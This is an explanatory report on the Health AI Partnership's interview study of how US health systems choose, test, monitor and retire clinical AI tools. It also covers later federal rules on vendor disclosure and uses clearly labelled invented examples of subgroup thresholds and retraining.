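# Health AI Partnership research on how health systems govern AI

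## What did the Health AI Partnership study, and whom did it ask?

The Health AI Partnership (HAIP) is a collaborative of American health systems and other organizations that works out how hospitals should choose, test and oversee artificial intelligence. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, a group attached to Duke University's health system, coordinates it. For HAIP's central study, *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2023), Kim, Boag and colleagues interviewed 89 people about how health systems adopt AI. The study examined organizational governance, meaning the committees, rules, roles and routines by which a health system decides which AI tools to use and monitors them. It sorted the answers into eight points at which a health system has to make a decision. Kim, Boag and colleagues presented the work in June 2023 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability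 and transparency.

### Origins and members

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (2021) announced the Health AI Partnership (HAIP) on December 23, 2021. The founders were Duke Health, Mayo Clinic, the University of California, Berkeley, the law firm DLA Piper and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a philanthropy that also paid for the work. According to the institute's *Health AI Partnership*, they planned to spend 12 months collecting what hospitals already did with medical AI and turning it into a free online curriculum. Kim and colleagues date the launch to April 2022, when they recruited the partner sites. The institute's *DIHI Impact Report* (2026) gives 2021, presumably counting from the announcement.

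Eleven healthcare organizations and two other partners joined. Six of the 11 were large academic health systems: Duke Health, Michigan Medicine, UCSF Health, NewYork-Presbyterian, Jefferson Health and Hackensack Meridian Health. Kaiser Permanente and Mayo Clinic are health systems that operate in several regions of the country. The other three were two nonprofits, OCHIN and the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation, and a health plan, WellCare NC. The nonprofits supply technology to community health centers and safety-net hospitals, which mainly treat poor and uninsured patients. WellCare NC operates under Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The two other partners, DLA Piper and UC Berkeley, were "ecosystem partners", HAIP's term for members outside healthcare delivery.

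Other sources give slightly different counts. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI* reports ten healthcare organizations and four ecosystem partners at the launch. The institute's *Health AI Partnership (HAIP) Inaugural Workshop*, from February 2023, lists all of the 11 except WellCare NC as health system partners.

The partnership had grown to at least 22 organizations by March 2024, according to Kim and Sendak (2024) in *Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, and to more than 35 by July 2026, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. After its seed grant, the Moore Foundation funded the partnership for two more years. HAIP charges nothing for participation or content. Its own leaders, Sendak, Kim and colleagues (2024), compared 21 bodies active in healthcare AI in *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* and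 listed HAIP as the only one without industry participation. It has since worked with Roche, the drug and diagnostics company, on a method for evaluating AI products. HAIP's independence from industry has some bearing on the interviews, because much of what hospital staff said concerned the companies that sell to them.

### The gap in oversight

The study begins by contrasting AI with older medical technologies. When a hospital adopts a new device, several bodies share the work of checking it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews safety and efficacy. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the large public insurance programs, decide on payment. A hospital committee then judges clinicians' requests, and outside purchasing groups negotiate prices and often do their own analyses.

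Other organizations provide oversight where FDA's is limited. FDA inspects only some of the pharmacies that mix drugs for individual patients, so the US Pharmacopeia, a standards body, writes rules for that work. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, certifies pharmacies that follow those rules. A laboratory test that a hospital develops for its own use does not need FDA approval, but Medicare and Medicaid pay only laboratories that hold a federal certificate.

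Kim and colleagues found no comparable arrangement for clinical AI. Many algorithms that support clinicians' decisions, or that rank patients for scarce services, may fall outside FDA's remit. Insurers had begun to pay for algorithms, but almost only for those that FDA regulates as devices. Buyers had trouble learning how a vendor had developed a product or how it performed elsewhere, and few hospitals beyond the largest research centers had staff who could evaluate products themselves. Kim and colleagues wrote that such large gaps in every layer of protection made the broad spread of poorly performing products "inevitable". They based this prediction on the structure of the system and did not measure how many poor products were in use.

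The Health AI Partnership researchers use antibiotics as a cautionary example. Alexander Fleming warned the public about penicillin resistance in 1945. American medical societies published coordinated hospital guidelines in 1997, but a federal rule did not make programs for the careful use of antibiotics a condition of CMS payment until 2019. Resistance caused 1.27 million deaths worldwide that year. The comparison illustrates the harm of delay but perhaps not much more, since resistance, unlike a bad model, spreads from patient to patient.

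The statute that sets FDA's remit has not changed. Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January 2026, explains which software that covers. A product must meet four conditions to escape regulation. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one condition rules out software that analyzes medical images or certain diagnostic signals. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another requires that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

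FDA did change its reading of a third condition in January, the one that excludes software that issues a specific output or directive. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that gave one answer instead of a list of options was a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA has removed this language. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions, FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules. The agency made the change without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual. Its commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation" of AI. Some single-answer tools can therefore reach hospitals with less federal review than in 2022, which leaves hospitals more dependent on their own checks.

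FDA has so far asked questions about devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other new content, but has set no rule for them. It issued a discussion paper on August 18 (FDA, 2026). Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in early November that hundreds of comments had come in, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Several of HAIP's first members are such centers. Beyond FDA, *Mapping AI regulation in health care*, an index of policies as of January 1, 2026, found mostly advisory documents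 about transparency and far fewer binding clinical rules. The gap that Kim and colleagues described in 2023 therefore remains largely open.

### The design sprint and the interviews

The researchers ran two projects side by side. Over six weeks in July and August 2022, they worked with the design consultancy IDEO.org to learn what guidance hospital leaders would find useful. They held seven unscripted video sessions of one to two hours, with 15 to 30 people in each. Three sessions were for health system leaders, two for outside experts on AI ethics, one for project leaders and one for representatives of the partner sites. Participants worked through exercises on where AI would make the most sense, who would decide, how those people learn about new technology, and what part ethics and equity might play. The designers then drafted insights and paper prototypes and revised them with the project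 team, after which the health system leaders corrected them.

The leaders wanted a shared and objective guide to adoption. The designers concluded that without one, the private incentives of people involved in a purchase outweigh safety, efficacy and equity. They also noted that patients and communities were absent from the decisions. The prototype guide was a series of mock decision points, to match how leaders already approached new technology.

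The interviews ran from April 2022 to January 2023. One to four project leaders conducted each interview by video, nearly always with a single interviewee. Interviews lasted about an hour, ranging from 34 to 82 minutes. They were semi-structured, so the interviewers had prepared questions but could follow up on the answers. Every interview covered four stages of adoption: finding a problem and procuring a tool, developing or adapting it, bringing it into clinical use, and managing it afterwards. The interviewers used a timer to give each stage at least ten minutes. Typical questions were how the organization decides whether to build or buy a tool, and who is responsible for a tool once it is running.

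| Group | Role or expertise | People |
|---|---|---|
| Partner sites (70) | Technical: data scientists, engineers, IT leaders | 34 |
| | Operational: managers of departments or facilities | 19 |
| | Clinical: frontline users or champions of AI tools | 12 |
| | Regulatory: compliance staff | 5 |
| Key informants (19) | Bias | 10 |
| | Ethics | 3 |
| | Community engagement | 3 |
| | Organizational behavior | 1 |
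| | Regulation | 1 |
| | Credentialing | 1 |

The key informants came from outside healthcare organizations. The researchers added them to cover perspectives that were poorly represented among health system staff. For both groups, they chose people for what they knew (purposive sampling) and found others through those participants (snowball sampling). Everyone they approached agreed to take part. These methods do not produce a cross-section of American hospitals and are not meant to.

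The researchers analyzed the transcripts using a modified form of grounded theory, which builds categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis against it. In the first round of coding, they labeled passages with short descriptions of the topic. In the second, they grouped related labels from among the most frequent and significant ones. They analyzed interviews as they went along and stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer raised new themes, a point called thematic saturation.

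### How much weight the interviews can bear

Long interviews were a sensible way to start studying a subject that few people had described before. A questionnaire can establish how many hospitals have an AI committee, but it is much less useful for finding out how a product bypasses the committee. One technical employee at a partner site explained that faculty members with a connection to a company sometimes bring its product into their own department, and that "we only find out about it later". This account is more believable because it reflects badly on the employer, and a survey designer might never have thought to ask about this route. It also helps that the interviews covered data scientists, managers, clinicians and compliance staff, who see different parts of the same process.

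Kim and colleagues do not count how many people held each view, and write only that "some" organizations did one thing and "many" participants thought another. Readers could infer little about hospitals in general from percentages in a purposive sample, but even a rough tally would have let them tell a theme raised by forty people from one raised by three. The researchers also set out to study both the current and the "aspirational" state of AI adoption, so their results mix what organizations do with what interviewees thought they ought to do. A recommendation from an experienced person is not evidence that anyone follows it or that it works, and the study has no data on patient outcomes.

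The sample also leans toward large organizations, which made up most of the partner sites. None of the sites was an independent community hospital or community health center, though OCHIN and the Parkland center work with such places. The number of interviewees per site isn't reported, so it is impossible to tell how far those two organizations offset the rest. Technical staff made up nearly half of the partner-site group. Clinicians were 12 of 70, or 16 with the four technical and operational staff who also held clinical posts. Neither patients nor employees of commercial AI vendors appear as a category, so the study includes no vendor response to the interviewees' complaints about vendors.

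Even if interviews with people from well-resourced institutions reached saturation, meaning that new themes stopped appearing, a rural hospital might have raised others. The study probably understates the problem, because a small hospital is unlikely to have the people or the information to judge a product if a large academic system lacks them. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes a later HAIP program for four community health centers and one community hospital. Saturation also does not imply agreement. The researchers had brought in ten experts on bias and three on ethics, but Sendak and colleagues later wrote that the interviews yielded no consensus on how to assess whether an AI tool would worsen health inequities.

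Then there is the matter of who was asking. By their listed affiliations, 14 of the 16 authors worked at Duke, Mayo Clinic, UC Berkeley or DLA Piper, all of them HAIP partners. Insiders get access, and the perfect acceptance rate probably owes something to that. But they were interviewing people from organizations that had joined their own project, and they had a stake in one conclusion in particular. Kim and colleagues report that health systems acknowledge an urgent need for shared standards. The founders had announced in December 2021, before the first interview, that they would produce standard practices and a curriculum. The finding may well be right, and the interviewees' accounts of duplicated work support it, but it was the premise of the project before it was a result. (The senior author, Mark Sendak, has since left the Duke institute to run Vega Health, a company that he spun out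 of Duke to bring AI tools to other hospitals.)

The eight decision points need the same care. According to the method section, the researchers identified the main themes after the second round of coding, using the decision-point framework from the design sprint. The framework therefore came at least partly from the sprint, and the interviews supplied the content, although the researchers write in their discussion that the qualitative research "revealed" the points. Interviewees were unlikely to be repeating a list they had been shown, because the interview guide followed the four broader stages and the first interviews took place before the sprint began. Still, another team could have divided the same transcripts into six points or ten. The researchers do not report how many people coded the transcripts or how far the coders agreed, and the paper has no section on limitations. It seems fair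 to treat the eight points as a good way to organize what people said, and to put more trust in the specific practices and difficulties under each heading than in the number eight.

The interviews ended in January 2023, and the printed quotations deal mostly with risk scores, image-reading tools and alerts. Generative AI tools that draft clinical notes hardly appear in the study, but by 2024 two of the five sites in HAIP's program for smaller providers had chosen them.

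### The eight decision points

In the order that Kim and colleagues give them, a health system has to:

1. Choose a problem that deserves attention, and ask whether AI would help with it.
2. Work out what an AI product would need in order to be a workable part of the solution, including money, data, staff and the agreement of those affected, and decide whether to build it or buy it.
3. Settle how to measure the model's performance and, separately, what would count as success for patients, staff and budgets.
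4. Design the new workflow, together with the people who will use the tool.
5. Test safety, effectiveness and fairness in the place where the tool will run, for instance in a silent trial, which means running the model on live patient data without showing its output to the clinicians giving care. Then go ahead or abandon it.
6. Launch the tool, explain it, train the staff, and build a degree of trust that stops short of blind reliance.
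7. Monitor the model, the way people use it and the results for patients, with someone clearly accountable for doing so.
8. Update the tool when circumstances change, or decommission it, which means taking it out of clinical use.

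## What gaps did it find in how hospitals choose, buy and test AI?

The first five decision points cover the steps before a tool enters routine care. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that some products reached a department without central review and that buyers often could not get the documents they needed to judge one. The interviewees also had no common standard for deciding whether a tool had passed its tests.

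### Choosing a problem

In some organizations, frontline workers brought their daily difficulties to leadership. In others, executives picked areas where they saw room to grow, sometimes before frontline staff had asked for help. Some organizations did both. Participants thought it was especially important for frontline staff to explain the context when executives raised a problem. They also pointed out that the people who operate a tool may not be the ones who benefit from it. Nurses may do extra work that benefits another department, and may resist unless they are consulted early.

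Other purchases began when a vendor got in touch or a clinician had contacts at a company. Some health systems had set up enterprise-wide governance committees to keep such products from bypassing review. Kim and colleagues do not report whether those committees stopped any purchases.

Organizations also differed in how they ranked problems. Some ranked them centrally, while others let each business unit decide within general criteria, such as the severity of the condition, the number of patients affected, feasibility, and the use of existing digital infrastructure. One technical employee looked for "harm, heat and heart", meaning figures that show the hospital doing badly, issues it has to take a stance on, and stories that move people.

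Participants worried that money would determine which problems hospitals addressed first. Departments with more resources are better able to spot opportunities and act on them, so the problems of radiology or cardiology could come before those of pediatrics or women's health. A central committee may not fix this, because if it scores proposals on feasibility and existing infrastructure, richer departments are likely to score higher on both.

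Interviewees' opinions on what AI should do varied widely, but many wanted it to make care more efficient, for example by sorting easy cases from hard ones so that physicians could spend their time on the hard ones. They also described many problems that software with simple decision rules could solve more cheaply and transparently than machine learning.

### Building or buying

Once a health system has chosen a problem to solve, it needs money, time, usable data, IT infrastructure, staff who understand both data science and clinical practice, and sometimes regulatory approval. Participants said these resources were often scattered and duplicated within a single organization, so it took a long time to work out whether a project was feasible.

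Buyers said they read the published literature and checked whether the product performed equally well for different groups of patients, whether anyone had validated it on a population like theirs, and whether it would fit their workflow and software. Much of this depends on information that only the developer could provide, and vendors often did not have it or would not share it. A contract can compel a vendor to hand over an existing validation study, but a missing study needs a different remedy.

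Hospitals also did not always choose products mainly for their accuracy. One clinician explained the choice of a stroke-imaging product with sensible business reasons that had little to do with whether it detects strokes: keeping down the number of vendors and interfaces, expanding later to other parts of the body, and finding a partner who might help commercialize the hospital's own tools.

Interviewees favored building a tool when none was on the market or when they distrusted the existing ones. A hospital that builds its own model can see how it works and fit it to its patients. They favored buying when a valid product already existed, or when they lacked the data and expertise to develop one. Buying also let them focus on implementation, where they felt they had the most to learn. Adapting a purchased model to a new setting costs money, however, and some participants thought that buying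 cost more overall. Hospitals that bought a tool also still had to comply with regulations and still feared legal liability.

### The argument about shifted costs

Kim and colleagues build an economic argument on these accounts. Vendors have an interest in presenting their products as outside FDA review, or as products for which the agency chooses not to enforce its rules. When it is unclear whether a product needs review, the hospital, rather than the vendor, has to establish that it is safe and effective. Each hospital that considers the product repeats this work, and poorer hospitals fall further behind. The researchers predict that even wealthy systems will eventually build their own tools instead of buying from vendors.

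Only some of this comes from the interviews. Participants reported missing documents, burdensome checks and duplicated capabilities, but the duplication they described was inside their own organizations. The expert on regulation said that many people asked how to keep a product unregulated, because regulated products take so much more time and money, which supports the claim about incentives. The researchers inferred the transfer of costs from vendors to hospitals, the waste across hospitals and the retreat from vendors, and the paper has no cost data to test these inferences.

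The inference about waste seems right for part of the work. If 50 hospitals each try to find out what data a vendor used to train a model, 49 of them are repeating a task that could be done once, by a regulator or through a shared file. But even after a perfect federal review, every hospital would still have to test the model on its own patients, because a model can perform well in one hospital and badly in the next.

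The researchers also report as a finding that uncertainty about best practice makes health systems reluctant to tell vendors and other health systems how they use and govern AI. None of the quotations printed for the first five decision points shows this reluctance, and the only related result for those points is a wish for more communication between organizations. The claim is plausible, but there is little published evidence for it.

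### Measures and workflow

Before testing a tool, a health system has to decide what to measure. Interviewees named the usual statistics, including sensitivity (the share of sick patients a model flags), specificity (the share of well patients it leaves alone) and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are sick). One bias expert preferred the false negative rate, the share of sick patients the model misses, calculated at the threshold the hospital will use. This rate reflects a concrete concern for patients, "who needs something, and who isn't getting it".

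A model can do well on all of these and still fail to help anyone, so participants wanted separate measures of success, but those were hard to agree on. Clinicians might define success by quality of life, and managers by fewer repeat admissions.

The fourth decision point, workflow, partly explains why a good model may not be useful. A bias expert's laboratory built an autocomplete tool for the notes that emergency staff write when they first assess a patient. The algorithm was "pretty spot on", but it did not fit the way clinicians worked and was less popular than expected. A clinician described the opposite mistake, in which developers find that a model needs a cognitive measure that nurses do not always record, so they add an alert to make nurses enter it every shift, which improves the model but gives nurses more work. Participants advised designing the new workflow before launch and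 changing as little as possible.

### Testing before launch

Retrospective validation is usually the easiest test to arrange. A team runs the model on old records and compares its output with each patient's label, the recorded outcome that the team treats as the right answer. Participants warned that labels are often wrong. A patient whose illness nobody diagnosed appears in the record as healthy, so a model that misses the same illness is scored as correct. An ethics expert said that people who have been shut out of care look sicker at baseline, and that those who work with the data come to regard this as normal.

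Many organizations therefore wanted a silent trial, which shows whether the model works with live data, including the gaps and delays. Clinicians never see the output, so patients' outcomes also reflect ordinary care. The trial can take many months. It does not correct the labels if the team checks the model against the same flawed charts, and it cannot show how clinicians will respond to an alert. To learn that, some organizations ran a pilot, using the tool openly on a subset of patients.

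One operational employee described a partial remedy for bad labels. The employee's team has several physicians judge the same cases, then compares how often the physicians agree with each other to how often they agree with the model. Similar rates are reassuring, although the physicians may all make the same mistakes. The employee called the judgment an art because there is no set threshold for passing.

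Participants also had no standard procedure for weighing evidence in the final decision on whether to use a tool, and wanted one. Health systems went ahead when all the interested parties were satisfied, and abandoned tools that were too expensive, impossible to integrate, no longer valuable or unsuccessful in a pilot. One interviewee's organization had dropped a model after a silent trial showed that it was not worth the cost. Participants also said that the evaluators were typically business administrators who didn't know enough about patient care. The expert on regulation, giving an outsider's impression, doubted that most health systems did any formal review when their record software offered a new AI feature and they had only to "click the box".

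### An invented example of subgroup testing

Participants recommended testing a model separately on different groups of patients, and adjusting its threshold if performance differed. An invented example shows why. A model gives every patient a risk score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. It misses 30 of the 200 patients who have the condition, or 15% overall. Group A contains 150 of these patients and group B contains 50. The model misses 15 in each group, which is 10% of the sick patients in group A and 30% of those in group B.

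The hospital now lowers the threshold for group B alone, so a lower score is enough to set off an alert. The false-alarm numbers are also invented.

| | Group A | Group B, original threshold | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sick patients | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Sick patients missed | 15 (10%) | 15 (30%) | 5 (10%) |
| Patients without the condition | 1,350 | 450 | 450 |
| False alarms | 135 (10%) | 45 (10%) | 90 (20%) |
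| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 44% | 33% |

With the change, the model identifies ten more sick patients in group B, and the two groups' miss rates become equal. It also raises 45 more false alarms, or 4.5 for each extra patient found, and well patients in group B now have twice the false-alarm rate of those in group A. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the condition. A false alarm matters little if it leads to a second look at the chart, but it can do harm if it leads to an invasive test. The change does not make the model better at distinguishing sick patients from well ones in group B. That would take better data or a different model.

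Flawed labels can make the calculation wrong. If 20 more people in group B were sick but never diagnosed, and the model missed them too, its true miss rate at the original threshold would be 35 of 70, or 50%.

Small samples also make miss rates hard to interpret. With 15 misses among 50 sick patients, the 95% confidence interval for group B's miss rate is about 19% to 44%, which suggests a real difference from group A. A small hospital with three misses among ten sick patients would have the same 30% miss rate, but its interval would be about 11% to 60%, so it could follow the advice exactly and still not know whether it had a problem.

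### How many hospitals test their tools

National surveys show more clearly than the interviews how common local testing is. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, members of larger health systems and hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test locally. This fits the interviewees' view that checking a product takes money and expertise.

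The figures for the following year are higher. According to a federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among users, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use it. The two analyses may count evaluation differently, so the rise could be smaller than it looks. Both also rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital can report evaluating its AI whether it ran one quick check on old records or a six-month silent trial.

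A more recent discussion suggests that the trouble with vendors has persisted. Nong, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in an abstract from a Minnesota conference, describe a September 2025 session with ten leaders from six of the state's health systems. The leaders said that vendors often gave them too little information to make an informed decision about a specific tool, and that they were still looking for ways to standardize evaluation. Their health systems used AI mainly for documentation and operations, and seldom for clinical purposes. The group was small, but its complaint about vendors closely matches what HAIP's interviewees had said roughly three years earlier.

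### What vendors must disclose

Between the HAIP interviews and the Minnesota session, the federal government began to require some of the missing information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, which hospitals use to keep patients' charts. Its HTI-1 rule gave developers of certified software until the end of 2024 to supply "source attributes" for the predictive tools in their products. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these include a tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 attributes in all, including who paid for the tool, how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

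These disclosures, often called model cards, gave HAIP's interviewees much of the information they had asked for, but only for some products. Developers had to provide them for predictive tools they supplied as part of certified health IT, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains. Companies that sold separate tools directly to hospitals did not have to provide model cards under this rule. Coverage was still broad, because 79% of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 had models from their record vendor.

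ONC finalized its HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026, removing the source attributes requirement and a related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers must meet the old requirements until December 28. ONC had proposed to cut 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and eventually cut 14, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, but it went ahead with its plan to remove the model card requirement.

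Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and review their safety, not clinicians at the bedside. HAIP's interviews support these commenters, because the people who complained about missing documents were describing a purchase. ONC's argument that safety is FDA's responsibility is also weak for the many decision-support tools that FDA does not review.

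Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) provides model clauses and a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems. HAIP also published a list of what to request from vendors in 2026. A large health system may be able to make a purchase depend on the answers, but a small hospital that relies on one vendor for its records has less bargaining power.

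## Who is responsible for an AI tool once it is in use?

Vendor documents and silent trials provide information about an AI tool before clinicians rely on it. The last three decision points cover launching the tool, monitoring it, and updating or retiring it. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that nobody was clearly responsible for the work after launch. Many had never updated or retired a model, so their answers about those steps partly describe what they hoped to do.

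### Launching a tool

Interviewees advised telling staff when a tool would arrive, who would use it and how, what it would do for them, and where to send questions and complaints. Announcements worked better when they came from clinicians staff already trusted. But one technical employee recalled a launch with a lot of communication, after which usage data showed that people were not using the tool.

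Organizations often trained staff through online courses and webinars. Participants agreed that many clinical and operational staff had heard of AI but knew little about it, and wondered whether training should also cover the basics. A bias expert preferred hands-on practice, with perhaps a hundred clinicians in a room working through ten selected cases on the real interface, but acknowledged that a hospital with little money might not be able to do this. Such a session could include cases the model gets wrong, which a webinar about the tool's benefits is less likely to cover.

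Interviewees wanted clinicians to trust a tool enough to use it, but not so much that they accepted its output without checking, a habit known as automation bias. They suggested that developers explain the model to users, that hospitals show results from their own patients, and that users take part early. One operational employee's organization had built a report listing the top five predictors behind a patient's high score.

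Most of these suggestions would increase trust, and few would limit it. The expert on regulation doubted that trust could stay at the right level, because doctors stop paying attention to a machine that is nearly always right and stop using one that is often wrong. In between is a "sweet spot" where they check the tool and correct it fairly often, but the expert also questioned whether so much checking would be a good use of physicians' time.

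This objection is serious for any hospital that counts on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes, because that safeguard weakens as the model improves. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke's health policy institute and Duke Health, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) also warn that human review is not foolproof, since users may rely too much on the software's output. Hospitals therefore need a way to find errors that does not depend on the person using the tool.

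### Three kinds of monitoring

Kim and colleagues distinguish technical monitoring, which checks the model's performance, from operational monitoring, which checks whether staff still use the tool as planned. Outcome monitoring covers patients' health, equity, finances and staff satisfaction.

Technical monitoring checks for drift, a change in a model's performance over time because patients, equipment, records or care have changed. A bias expert mentioned two ordinary causes, a new format for diagnosis codes and a move from one x-ray machine to another. If the new machine produces images with a different contrast, the model's scores can shift even though the patients are the same. Participants wanted technical, clinical and operational staff to meet when a model drifts and decide whether to retune it.

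These methods suit models that produce a score. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a patient safety nonprofit, says the standard measures do not fully apply to generative AI, where someone has to judge the text for accuracy, completeness, tone and safety. It suggests structured review by clinicians as one early approach. That adds work for the people already supposed to check the drafts.

Participants named staff turnover as the biggest challenge for operational monitoring. A clinic trains its staff on a tool, some of them leave, and their replacements may never hear of it. Newer tools also push older ones aside. Participants recommended thorough documentation for every tool and new jobs dedicated to this monitoring. One technical employee favored packaging each model's code with the software environment it runs in, so that colleagues could keep the model running if its developer left.

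The results of outcome monitoring are the hardest to interpret. A hospital may introduce an alert together with a new treatment protocol, more follow-up care and different duties for the team. Comparing deaths before and after the launch measures the combined effect of all these changes and anything else that changed in the meantime. To isolate the alert's effect, the hospital would need a similar group of patients who received the new protocol without the alert.

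A hospital may not always need to know how much the alert itself contributes. If the package as a whole helps patients, there is a good case for keeping it. The alert's own contribution matters when the vendor's contract is up for renewal, or when a simple rule might do the same job. Participants added that measures chosen before launch become less relevant after a tool has been in use for some time. The expert on regulation thought most health systems were bad at tracking outcomes in general, a problem that better oversight of AI alone would not fix.

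### How often to check

Across organizations and uses, reported monitoring ranged from around the clock to once every three years. Some of this variation is reasonable, because software can check a data feed constantly but clinicians can't review a model's performance that often. But Kim and colleagues do not link the intervals to particular tools, so readers can't tell whether the riskiest tools were monitored most often.

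One bias expert wanted every algorithm reassessed quarterly. Participants also wanted extra checks after software updates or unexpected events, such as the arrival of new equipment. Without these checks, a hospital that reviews its models every three years and replaces its x-ray machines a month after a review could use a drifting model for almost three years before the next review.

Participants also suggested ways for users to report problems. One technical employee doubted that users would be good at diagnosing what had gone wrong and thought they would notice only that the computer was "telling them something funky". The employee therefore considered round-the-clock technical support essential, but called it expensive and hard to build.

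Intervals for monitoring and maintenance can also differ within one institution. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation monitors its AI tools and maintains Sepsis Watch, a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection.

| Task at Duke | Interval |
|---|---|
| Check that input data are accurate, complete and current | Continuous |
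| Compare the model's performance with its results in training | Monthly, quarterly or yearly |
| Review outcomes | Twice a year for most tools |
| Sepsis Watch: update the lists that group related data codes | Every six months |
| Sepsis Watch: train users | Twice a year |
| Sepsis Watch: convene the governance committee | Monthly |

Duke has its own data scientists and has worked on such tools for years. The list gives an idea of how much recurring work a single model creates, and a hospital with 20 models would have to repeat much of it for each one.

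### The trouble with retraining

A technical employee argued that retraining a model on recent records does not work when its performance falls, because the model has changed the care that produces those records. Kim and colleagues say more cautiously that a model often cannot simply be retrained.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with a certain pattern of vital signs, and 200 of them become critically ill. A model trained on their records gives the pattern a risk of 20%. The hospital sets its alert threshold at 15%, so nurses receive alerts for all of the next year's 1,000 patients and treat them early. That year, 80 become critically ill. If the hospital retrains the model on that year's records, the model gives the same pattern a risk of 8%. The alerts and early treatment stop, and the number of critically ill patients climbs back toward 200.

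The original model would look worse even before anyone retrained it, because the share of alerts followed by critical illness fell from an expected 20% to 8%. A monitoring team could mistake this success for drift. A technical employee whose team worked on a depression model planned to track referrals and patients' long-term depression instead of accuracy, because a useful prediction should lead to treatment that changes the outcome.

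The problem arises when staff act on a prediction and their action changes what the model was predicting. It is less severe for a model that finds fractures on x-rays, since treating a broken bone does not alter the original image, but radiologists who rely on the model may still carry its mistakes into the labels for the next version. A hospital can record which patients triggered an alert and what treatment they received, and take both into account. But clinicians choose whom to treat for reasons the record may omit, and withholding alerts for some patients to get a cleaner comparison would be hard to justify if the alerts seem to help.

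Interviewees recommended finding out what was wrong before updating anything. If a model still performs well but people use it less, one bias expert would ask half a dozen users whether they are tired of its alarms or find the interface awkward, problems that retraining would not fix.

### Retiring a tool

Participants said they would consider decommissioning a model if it performed poorly, raised safety concerns, or lost its clinical value or funding, or if a better model became available. Few had done so. The main examples were software that some organizations built during the COVID-19 pandemic, including tools for managing hospital capacity, and later stopped finding useful. These were probably easier to decommission than most models, because the emergency that justified them had passed.

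One operational employee called decommissioning "really, really hard". Participants said it was especially difficult when nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring the model, although they agreed that a model with a serious safety problem should be withdrawn urgently. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow before launch, so staff know how to work without the tool if the hospital has to switch it off. This seems sensible, particularly when the tool has replaced a manual check that newer staff never learned.

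### Who should own the work

Participants often recommended a central group with its own resources to monitor AI tools. They also proposed that clinical, technical and statistical staff share responsibility for each model. One clinician described this as a triangle of the clinician who owns the model, the developer or vendor who maintains it, and a statistician who regularly checks whether its predictions are still accurate. The clinician thought the statistician's role was the one missing.

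The triangle covers the necessary skills, but clinicians are short of time. A bias expert said the clinician in charge of one project probably shouldn't also have to run the tool, because "She has a full-time job". Shared responsibility can also recreate the original gap if each of the three assumes another will act. A hospital would still have to say who can switch the tool off. The two proposals are fairly compatible if a central group does the routine checks and a named clinician makes the decisions about care.

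The lack of clear owners for AI tools seems to have persisted. Joyce and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that clear accountability for individual tools "is often lacking in practice". They drew on a workshop in September 2025 and on calls with health systems and others. The workshop included people from Duke and OCHIN, both HAIP members, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The paper also does not count how many hospitals lack an owner for their tools.

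Health AI Partnership researchers recommend that each tool have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology. A hospital needs its own technology owner even for a product it buys, and some health systems give the role to someone in IT. The researchers also recommend that a separate governance team oversee the owners and, if possible, that no owner sit on that team.

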